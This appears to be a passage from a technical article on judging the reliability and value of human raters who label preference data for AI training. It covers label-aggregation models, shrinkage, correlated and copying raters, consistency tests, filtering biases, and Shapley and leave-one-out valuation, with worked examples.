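Huang and colleagues also removed parts of RGPO to see which of them helped. They used DPO, one of the language models and a benchmark of difficult questions called Arena-Hard:

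| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unweighted votes | 43.7% |
| Unweighted votes, agreement weighting only | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and agreement weighting | 46.6% |
| Unweighted votes, least confident pairs removed | 45.2% |

The Dawid-Skene labels supplied most of the gain, but some of that may come from discarding ambiguous pairs rather than from identifying reliable raters. The Dawid-Skene model classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under the unweighted vote, so more pairs were dropped from training. Simply removing the pairs where raters had expressed the least confidence achieved about half the gain of the full method.

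The reliability scores are less useful for judging individuals. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few were below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with these low scores had mainly labelled very few items. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no rater identifiers, so its six "raters" are only positions in a list of labels. The equations also contain no term for item difficulty, although Huang and colleagues write that the scores account for it. Raters are penalized less for disagreeing with an uncertain label, but this protects them less than GLAD does when items are difficult.

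### Shrinking noisy estimates

A laboratory can avoid overreacting to scores based on few labels by using shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate toward the group average:

shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

Here *V* is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate, and τ² is the variance of true values across raters. Suppose a rater seems to score answers 6 points higher than average, with *V* = 9 and τ² = 3. Then ω = 3 / 12 = 0.25, and the estimate shrinks from +6 to +1.5. With nine times as many ratings, *V* would fall to about 1, ω would rise to 0.75, and the same raw estimate would shrink only to +4.5.

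An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raters' raw estimates, using zero if the result is negative. For the 50 equally accurate raters in the earlier gold-item example, this estimate will usually be close to zero, so the luckiest rater's 89% will shrink most of the way back to 80%. If the raters' true accuracies instead had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 89% would shrink to about 85.5%.

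*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses shrinkage to correct for differences in how people use a 0–100 scale. For each of 1,394 raters in PRISM, Raj fitted a straight line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. The slope describes how widely the person spreads out their ratings, and the offset describes how generous they are. Raj then shrank both toward the average and tested the lines on ratings not used to fit them.

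| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines after shrinkage | 23.33 |

The error with shrinkage was 8.58% lower than with one line for everyone. Most of the improvement came from giving each person a separate line, and shrinkage contributed the last 0.4 points. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward scores, because a person's usual rating helps predict their next one. The method also reduced error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. But with reward models trained to score coherence, it increased the error on two of three models from the Llama family.

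Shrinkage left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair unchanged at 68.34%, because the correction is an upward-sloping line, which never changes which of two answers has the higher score. The correction can still affect training that uses the size of the gap between scores. The average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss on a typical pair barely changed and a minority of unusual raters accounted for the gain.

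PEBS does not rank raters by quality. A rater with an offset of +6 scores generously, but may be better or worse than a stricter colleague.

### When several raters copy one source

Shrinkage corrects for chance but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose A and B work independently, C copies A, and all three are right 80% of the time. A and C then agree on every item, and each agrees with B on 68% of items. From these agreement rates, the three-rater formula estimates A and C's accuracy at 100% and B's at 68%. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived similar formulas for three medical tests and warned that they have no basis when errors are not independent.

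A larger panel can do even worse. Suppose three raters copy one source, perhaps the same chatbot, that is right 70% of the time. Two others work independently and are right 90% of the time. The copiers always form a majority, so a Dawid-Skene fit that starts from the majority vote begins with the source's labels as the truth. The copiers match those labels every time and get an estimated accuracy of 100%. An independent rater matches them when that rater and the source are both right or both wrong:

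0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

Further rounds do not correct the mistake, because the model now gives the copiers' labels overwhelming weight. The final labels are right 70% of the time. If the laboratory counted the source only once and weighted everyone correctly, the labels would be right 93.6% of the time. The two independent raters are both right on 81% of items, and the source's label would correctly break the tie on 70% of the 18% where they disagree. These two raters are the most accurate but score lowest, so a laboratory that dismissed raters by score would dismiss them first.

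Collecting more labels makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Three independent raters with 70% accuracy would all agree on only 37% of items, whereas the copiers agree on all of them. Under a model that assumes independence, this agreement is much more likely if the copiers are always right. Each additional item typically multiplies the likelihood of the wrong estimates, relative to that of the true accuracies, by about 2.7.

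Adding a few gold items to the fit hardly helps. If 40 of 1,040 items are gold, the copiers will get about 12 of them wrong, which lowers their estimated accuracy only to 98.8%. The laboratory should therefore also score each rater on the gold items alone. The copiers would get about 70% right and the independent raters about 90%, which would differ enough from the model's estimates to reveal the problem.

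Medical and survey researchers have found large errors of this kind in real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) reproduces results from Pepe and Janes for three hearing tests on 666 people. One test had a false-positive rate of 40.1% when compared with a trusted reference test, but a model that assumed independence estimated the rate at 12.9%. The model also underestimated the false-positive and false-negative rates of the other two tests.

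Spencer's second example is a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records showed that 25.0% of those who had received one failed to report it when asked for their worst grade, but the model estimated only 1.2%. People who concealed or forgot a grade on one question probably did the same on another, so their consistent answers looked accurate.

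Torrance (1994), a master's thesis on diagnostic tests, found the same direction of bias as in the copying example: such models underestimate the error rates of observers who depend on one another and overestimate those of independent observers in the same group. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the bias is generally small even when a shared influence on two tests is moderately strong. Torrance‐Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, also found that the bias is often small, but that it can be serious when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms. Safety labelling can meet both conditions, since most answers are harmless and some raters flag too many of them.

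AI judges are especially likely to share mistakes because many of them were trained on similar data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use the term "correlation collapse" for panels that seem confident because their members have the same bias. They studied 17 AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes comparing pairs of chatbot answers. The judges' majority verdict was wrong on 34% of items, and still wrong on 22% of the half to which a Dawid-Skene model gave the highest confidence. A score that also used other signals, including whether verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, reduced this to 19.5%.

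### Allowing for correlated raters

Statisticians can relax the independence assumption by adding terms for the connections between raters. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add one for every pair. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if the judge votes no. For a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

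exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ)

*h*ⱼ measures how readily judge *j* votes yes. *W*ⱼₖ is positive when judges *j* and *k* vote yes together more often than the true label explains, and if every *W* is zero, the model reduces to the independent one. In a simple version, the connections *W* don't depend on the true label, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with less weight on redundant judges. In a more flexible version, the connections do depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence of that label. For example, judges might agree much more on toxic comments than on harmless ones.

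Balasubramanian and colleagues tried both versions with six AI judges on three tasks. They fitted the models without using the true labels and averaged accuracy over 20 trials:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Same connections for both labels | Separate connections for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
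| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for correlation between the judges helped more than weighting them by reliability. However, six judges form only 15 pairs, and each model had at least 1,000 items to learn from. The 227 raters in MultiPref form 25,651 pairs, many of which may never label the same item, so a laboratory could not estimate a separate correlation for each pair.

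Modeling groups is more practical for large pools of people. The 2024 review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes a version of Dawid-Skene that groups raters whose answers are strongly related, for instance because they had similar training. If the three copiers were in one group, a model could treat their shared answer as one piece of evidence. Spencer describes another approach, which gives each item a hidden effect that influences several raters at once, such as a confusing phrase that misleads them all. Such models can be hard to fit reliably because several explanations may match the same labels about equally well.

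Before choosing a more complicated model, Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking whether raters' answers remain correlated after allowing for the estimated labels. In the copying example, the fitted model predicts that the two independent raters will agree on 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of items, but they agree on 82%, so the model must be wrong. However, this unexplained agreement makes the independent raters look like the ones working together. The check can show that some raters' answers are dependent, but identifying the copiers takes other evidence, such as accuracy on gold items.

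### From reliability to marginal value

A rater's marginal value depends partly on their reliability but also on who else is on the panel, so even a perfect reliability estimate doesn't measure it. D, who is right 60% of the time, adds 3.2 points to a panel of A and B, but nothing if E is already on it. A, B and E can never tie, and under correct weighting D's vote counts for less than a third as much as any of theirs, so D can never change the result.

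The voting rule can matter just as much. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Under majority vote, the panel is right when both weaker raters are right, or when they split and the stronger one is right, which happens 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 79.2% of the time. Adding the weaker pair to the stronger rater therefore lowers accuracy by 10.8 points. If the laboratory weights the votes correctly, the stronger rater's vote always decides the outcome, so adding the weaker pair doesn't change accuracy. The two weaker raters alone would be right 60% of the time, with a coin breaking ties, so the stronger rater's marginal value is 19.2 points under majority vote and 30 points under weighted voting.

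## Telling a different view from noise

Label-aggregation models treat disagreement as error, but on questions of taste, harm or politics, a rater who keeps disagreeing with the pool may hold a view that the rest of the pool lacks. Marking that rater down would discard useful information. Raters also disagree because they aren't paying attention, or because they have to give an answer and make one up. A laboratory has to work out which explanation fits each rater.

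Some disagreement is related to raters' backgrounds. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, partly because most of the variation was between prompts.

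*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a label-aggregation model that aims to protect minority views by estimating a separate true label for each group and scoring raters against their own group. In a simulation of 150 raters, about a fifth of them from a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items, NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with the raters' true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the model requires each rater's group as an input and assumes that attentive members of a group all agree, so it can still score a dissenter within a group as careless.

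### How the outcome changes a rater's value

The same rater can make a panel worse at finding the majority's view and better at predicting what the whole population thinks. Suppose a laboratory asks yes-or-no questions about harm. On 40% of them, everyone in the population holds the same view. On the other 60%, the population splits 60–40. Raters A and B always hold the majority view, but each independently misreads 20% of the questions and gives the opposite answer. The laboratory can add one of three people:

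- E holds the majority view and is as careful as A and B.
- F is equally careful but holds the minority view on every divisive question.
- G flips a coin.

F's answers match the majority view on 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of questions. Under majority vote, F's marginal value is therefore 0.32 × (0.44 − 0.5), or −1.9 points. If the laboratory instead uses the panel's share of votes to predict the share of the population that holds the majority view, F is the best of the three:

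| Third rater | Accuracy against majority view | Typical error in predicted share | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 34.6 points | 27.8 points |
| E, majority view | 89.6% | 30.6 points | 26.4 points |
| F, minority view | 78.1% | 26.3 points | 24.6 points |
| G, coin | 80% | 32.5 points | 29.3 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Even the coin-flipper reduces it at first, because random votes pull a one-sided panel toward an even split. The laboratory can get the same benefit without adding a rater by shrinking the panel's share toward 50%. In the last column, it does this by adding one imaginary vote, half yes and half no. With that adjustment, F still improves the prediction, but G makes it worse.

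F's advantage also depends on no one else on the panel sharing F's view. Once F has joined A and B, adding a second rater like F would reduce the unshrunk error from 26.3 to 24.9 points, but adding E would reduce it to 24.0.

Finer rating scales can reveal more about a population if the laboratory combines the ratings well. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 of them to predict the spread of answers among the other 19, either by averaging the answers and shrinking the result toward a typical spread or by training a neural network.

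With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five-point answers it needed 44% fewer people than averaging did, and with 11-point answers 54% fewer. Averaging loses information because it estimates the share of people below a score only by counting the raters below it. Suppose a harsh rater who usually gives a −5 gives a −1 instead. Both scores count as negative, but when this rater gives the milder one, most other people will probably answer positively. The network can learn this pattern, so a rater with unusual opinions may still be useful for predicting everyone else's.

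Kagrecha and colleagues made the coarser scales by grouping the 11-point answers, and people might have answered differently on a real five-point scale. With five-point answers, the network needed 29% fewer people on a measure closer to preference training. But it needs extra answers for training, and counting these reduced the saving to 20% in a worked example with 10,000 items.

### Tests that need no agreement with others

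Before paying for F's view, a laboratory needs evidence that F has one. Asking for a written reason is a weak test. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. The explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer 200 times. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some justified an answer they had not picked. One praised the accuracy of an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet. However, missing a swap does not prove that the original choice was random. The page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and some people's reasons still fitted the answer they had chosen.

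Hidden repeats are more informative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe them alongside three similar tests:

| Test | What the laboratory does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Shows the same item later | A rater who always gives the same score passes |
| Reversed order | Swaps the positions of two answers | A rater who always picks the longer answer passes |
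| Rewording | Makes the same request in different words | The new wording may change the meaning |
| Related items | Compares ratings on items that raise the same issue | The rater may have good reasons to treat them differently |

None of the four can detect someone who consistently applies the wrong standard, such as a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "friendly".

Even sincere raters change their minds fairly often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

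Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, they always scored it within one point of their original score. Someone choosing scores at random would do that about half the time. Yet on similarity of meaning, the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.33 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Much of their disagreement therefore probably came from lasting differences in how they judged meaning, which a score based on consensus would have counted as error.

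Reversing the order of the answers identifies raters who favour a position on the screen. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer passes an ordinary repeat test but switches answers whenever the two swap places. AI judges often have this problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four AI judges and on 53% for the least consistent, about the rate expected from random choice. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. Raters who favour opposite sides can produce an even split across a pool, so a laboratory should test each rater separately.

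Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, each at least 20 items after the original, but that is enough to catch only extreme cases. If a rater's true consistency is 68%, the standard error after 20 repeats is about 10 points, so the laboratory cannot reliably distinguish that rater from one who answers at random and is consistent 50% of the time. Repeating 5% of a 2,000-item workload gives 100 repeats and a standard error of 4.7 points. For five raters with that workload, paid $0.50 an item, the repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

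Consistency tests also miss a common kind of careless rater. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined a safety dataset and a survey of online workers. The survey's creators had identified 59 of its 330 participants as spammers. Most spammers' answers had about the same spread as honest participants' answers. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over, so they would get a perfect score on repeated ratings. A few gold items with clear answers at both ends of the scale would catch them.

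### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange with the same model twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they used three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request that mentioned maximising power. The second wording may have sounded more innocent, so the rater could have misread the request rather than lacked a view.

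Their best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and computed for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

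A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random from all their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the published figure. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, whose labels change easily.

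The ratio can also penalise good judgment. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about keeping one's own address private and 95 to a request for a stranger's address. Both prompts concern privacy, so the scores count as inconsistent, while a rater who gives 80 to anything that mentions privacy would look perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore remove some raters who read the prompts closely.

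Filtering by this ratio tends to remove raters who see less harm in the prompts. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average, and a rater's inconsistency correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. A laboratory that used the filter would therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would also get a better reward model. The filter does not seem to remove particular demographic groups, since age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio.

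Other filters can affect groups unequally. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, gave a language model ten of a person's judgments about offensive comments and had it predict the rest. They dropped anyone whose answers the model predicted poorly. At their preferred threshold, they kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in another, and generally kept Democrats at the highest rate. The test can't show whether Democrats were more consistent or the model was better at predicting them.

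Filters based on agreement can remove honest dissenters instead of spammers. Fleisig and colleagues found that this happened often with all three methods they tested, including MACE and Cohen's kappa. Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters worked best. Beyond about 5%, the average of the remaining labels moved away from the honest raters' average, even though spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools.

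A laboratory should remove people only for failures that are hard to explain as opinion, such as giving conflicting answers to many repeated items. It should also compare the spread of views before and after filtering. If one side of a disputed question loses far more raters than the other, the laboratory should check those raters by hand before dropping their labels.

### When a rater's state changes

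A rater's judgment may also shift with working conditions, which would be neither random noise nor a settled view. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share *f* of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the more supportive answer by *δ*, the probability across the whole pool rises by *f* × *δ*.

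In one of their illustrations, *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 points, so a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47. A reward model that fits these labels exactly would score the supportive answer 0.12 points higher. Training can magnify this small lead. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, the shift would multiply the fully trained model's odds of giving the supportive answer over the other by 3.3. As with other shared errors, hiring more raters under the same conditions would not help, and agreement between raters would not reveal the problem.

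So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but they have no direct evidence that it changes preference labels, and their numbers are illustrative. They make five predictions, including that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing that prediction requires records that only laboratories and their suppliers hold. Their planned pilot study would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of the open model Tulu 3 on 200 prompts. This would test whether their measures of style work, but not whether stress affects raters.

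A laboratory could test the idea more directly with hidden repeats. It could randomly assign some raters to a block of distressing items and others to a neutral block of the same length, and show both groups the same comparisons before and after the block. If only the first group moved toward the more supportive answers, the distressing items would be the likely cause, and the laboratory could change the schedule instead of marking down the raters.

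## Removing one rater at a time: leave-one-out, Shapley values and influence functions

The easiest way to find out what a rater adds is to delete their labels, combine the remaining ones again and see how much the outcome changes. This change is the rater's *leave-one-out value*, or their marginal value in the full pool.

If the outcome is label accuracy, the laboratory needs expert labels for some of the items but doesn't have to train any models. It can remove each rater in turn and rerun the vote in a few seconds.

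A rater's estimated value depends only on the items where that rater changes the result. Suppose A, B and E from the earlier example label 100 expert-checked items. E's vote matters only on the 32 or so where A and B disagree. The laboratory would on average estimate E's value at 9.6 points, with a standard error of 2.7, if it counts a tie as half right. If D, who is right 60% of the time, replaced E, the true value would be 3.2 points and the standard error 2.8, so D could easily appear to add nothing. The laboratory would need about 600 checked items for an 80% chance of distinguishing D from a rater who adds nothing.

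### Weighting people by what they contribute

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used leave-one-out values to improve forecasts. Their contribution-weighted model starts from a crowd whose members each estimate the probability of an event. If *m* is the crowd's average estimate, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the crowd's score on a yes-or-no question is

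*S* = 100 − 100 × (*o* − *m*)²

A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% always scores 75. The contribution of person *j* is the average change in this score across the *N*ⱼ events that *j* answered:

*C*ⱼ = Σ (*S* with *j* − *S* without *j*) / *N*ⱼ

The model then drops everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weights the others' forecasts of new events in proportion to *C*ⱼ.

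*Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which nine people put the chance of an event at 20% and a tenth puts it at 70%, raising the average to 25%. If the event happens, the tenth person's forecast raises the crowd's score from 36 to 43.75, a contribution of 7.75 points. The contribution would be zero if the tenth person had also said 20%. It would also be zero on an easy question where everyone correctly said 90%, even though each person would score 99. High contributions therefore go to people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong.

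Budescu and Chen tested the model on forecasts that 1,233 volunteers made about 104 current events. They analysed the 420 people who answered at least ten questions, and predicted each event using weights calculated from the other events.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
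| All 420 people, equal weights | 83.73 |
| The 220 most accurate people, weighted by their own accuracy | 80.07 |
| All 420 people, weighted by their own accuracy | 77.35 |

Weighting by contribution beat weighting by individual accuracy by 8 to 11 points. However, accuracy weights did worse here than the plain average, so the plain average is the harder test. Contribution weighting beat it by 4.5 points, and most of that gain came from choosing whom to include. On 90 later events, with weights set only from events that had already ended, contribution weighting scored 87.90 against 83.56 for the plain average and did better on 71 of the 90. It did worse on the 16 economic events.

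In a second study, Budescu and Chen used professional forecasts of European inflation and growth. For inflation, the model again beat the plain average, scoring 60.97 against 57.86. For growth, both scored lower than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, so there was little expertise to find. Of the 76 people who had made at least ten inflation forecasts, 15 scored worse on average than an equal-probability forecast but still made positive contributions, probably because they relied on clues that the others missed. Choosing forecasters by accuracy would have excluded these people, even though they improved the group's forecast.

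Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), in *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, tested the model on a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The model performed better when people had trained in probability or worked in teams. It still performed well when people dropped out at random, when less of their past record was available, and when the researchers added hypothetical forecasters who meant to mislead. Real people who know the formula may be harder to guard against.

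All of this evidence comes from forecasting, so the model would have to be adapted for people who rate AI answers. A laboratory could replace the average forecast with the share of raters who prefer one answer, and the event with an expert's verdict. It would also have to allow for panel size, because each person has less effect on the average of a larger panel. If 99 people had said 20%, the person who said 70% would have contributed only 0.8 points instead of 7.75. Unless the laboratory compares people on panels of the same size, raters on small panels can outscore equally good raters on large ones.

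### Retraining without one rater

Better labels don't always produce a better model, so a laboratory may prefer to measure each rater's effect on the reward model. The direct method is to train the model once on everyone's comparisons, then retrain it once for each rater with that person's comparisons left out. For 100 raters, this takes 101 training runs.

One training run with a rater's data and one without it are rarely enough, because training runs differ even on the same data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports the effect of removing single images from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and retraining with ten random seeds. The average p-value for the effect of an image was 0.761, so the effects were generally indistinguishable from chance.

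A rater supplies more than one example, but a rater's effect can still be small compared with other variation. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three sets of comparisons that researchers had sampled to be alike. Reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. That is more than the 0.4 points the original reward model gained from the whole team's labels when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers.

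Pairing the runs removes some of the noise. In a test of data attribution methods, *LoRIF* (2026) trained each pair of models from the same starting weights and on the same batches in the same order, but left one example out of one model's training data. Measuring the effects of 50 examples still took 2,550 training runs across 50 seeds.

The estimate in an earlier section was that one random clicker among 100 raters might lower a reward model's accuracy by 0.045 points. Suppose the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The laboratory would then need about 178 pairs for the effect to reach twice its standard error. Testing all 100 raters this way would take about 18,000 runs. If ten raters were equally careless and the laboratory removed them together, two pairs would be enough. Retraining is therefore more useful for comparing suppliers, or groups of raters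 with different training, than for judging one person.

Some researchers define influence in ways that account for randomness between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence by how easily one can distinguish the distribution of results across runs with the data from the distribution without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that removing data can also change how much the trained models vary. A rater's labels might leave average accuracy unchanged but make a bad run more likely, which a comparison of averages would miss.

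### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Even without noise, leave-one-out values can mislead when two people do the same work. Suppose red-teamers P, Q and R test a model. P and Q both find faults 1 to 3, and R finds fault 4. If P leaves, Q's reports still cover the first three faults, so P's leave-one-out value is 0. Q's is also 0, and R's is 1. The three values add up to 1, although the team found four faults.

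The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides all four. It imagines the team joining one person at a time, credits each person with whatever they add on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | P adds | Q adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| P, R, Q | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Q, P, R | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Q, R, P | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| R, P, Q | 3 | 0 | 1 |
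| R, Q, P | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1** |

For a pool *N* of *n* people, the same calculation is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that doesn't contain person *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of people in *S*. If people join in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that the members of *S*, and no one else, join before *i*. For P, the empty group has a weight of 1/3 and the group containing only R has a weight of 1/6. P adds three faults to each of these groups and none to any group that contains Q, so P's value is 3 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 1.5.

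Leave-one-out values are for deciding whom to drop. They correctly show that the team can lose either P or Q without missing any more faults, but that it needs R. The values apply to only one departure at a time. Dropping both P and Q would make the team miss three more faults, so the laboratory has to recalculate the values after either one leaves.

Shapley values are for sharing credit. With a $400 team bonus, P and Q would get $150 each and R would get $100. Using these values to choose whom to drop would be a mistake, because R has the lowest value but is the only person whose departure would leave a fault unfound.

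Businesses have started to use Shapley values to set payments. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a programme that pays publishers and other data providers when AI agents use their work. Parallel, a startup building a search engine for agents, runs Index and sets the amounts by estimating each source's Shapley value.

Shapley values can give a rater credit for copying another. In the earlier panel where C copies A, each of the three raters is right on 80% of items, and so is the panel. That is 30 points better than a coin flip. Whoever joins first adds all 30 points, and each rater is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 10. That includes C, who did no independent work. A rater could also gain credit by opening extra accounts.

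Calculating exact Shapley values requires the outcome for every possible group of raters. For 20 raters there are about a million groups, which is manageable if the laboratory only has to recount votes. For larger pools, analysts draw random joining orders and average each rater's contribution over them. In the red-team example, P adds either 0 or 3, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of 0.15.

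Individual values also shrink as a pool grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derived an approximation for a contributor who joins a large pool of *I* data owners. It has three parts: the size of the contributor's dataset relative to the average, how far the data differ from the pool's in ways that affect the outcome, and the factor

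(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*I* − 1)) / *I*

This factor is 0.28 for 10 contributors and 0.0075 for 1,000, so the same data would be worth about 1/38 as much in the larger pool. Any fixed amount of noise in the outcome would then be about 38 times as large relative to the data's value. The approximation assumes that the other contributors are independent draws from one population, which would not hold if many of them copied the same chatbot.

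### Shapley values for preference data

When the outcome is a trained model's behaviour, every combination of contributors needs its own training run. With *n* contributors this means 2ⁿ − 1 runs, or 511 for nine. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) reduced this to *n* runs, one for each source of preference data, in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*.

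Tamine and colleagues' method applies to direct preference optimization and related techniques, which start from a reference model and change how probable one answer is relative to another. They consider training on one source at a time, with the latest model as the new reference. They prove that, if each stage reaches its exact optimum, every source shifts the log-odds between two answers by a fixed amount, whatever came before it. The shifts add up, so the order of the sources doesn't matter.

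A laboratory can therefore train one model on each source separately and estimate the log-probabilities for any combination *S* by adding the changes:

score of answer *y* = log π₀(*y*) + Σ [log πᵢ(*y*) − log π₀(*y*)]

Here π₀ is the original model, πᵢ is the model trained only on source *i*, and the sum covers the sources in *S*. Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability. Training on the first source alone raises the log-odds of answer A over answer B by 1.0, and training on the second alone lowers them by 0.4. The formula predicts that training on both would raise them by 0.6, giving A and B relative probabilities of 65% and 35%.

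Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the predictions on four families of small language models. They split UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers, into nine sources by where the prompts came from, and trained models on groups of three, six and nine sources, in three different orders. The gap between the predicted log-odds and those of the trained models was at most twice the gap between two training runs with different seeds. Changing the order of the sources had an effect no larger than that.

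They then calculated Shapley values for the nine sources, scoring the answers that each combination favoured with three reward models, which gave broadly similar results. Several sources contributed almost nothing, including most of those derived from FLAN, a collection of instruction data. On one of the reward models, the values for ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, differed clearly from the rest.

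These results don't yet show that the method works for individual raters. The nine sources differed in their prompts, but raters often label the same prompts and differ in their judgments. One rater's few hundred comparisons may also be too few to train a model on, while a source has enough. Errors could build up too, since a prediction for 100 raters would sum 100 separately estimated changes.

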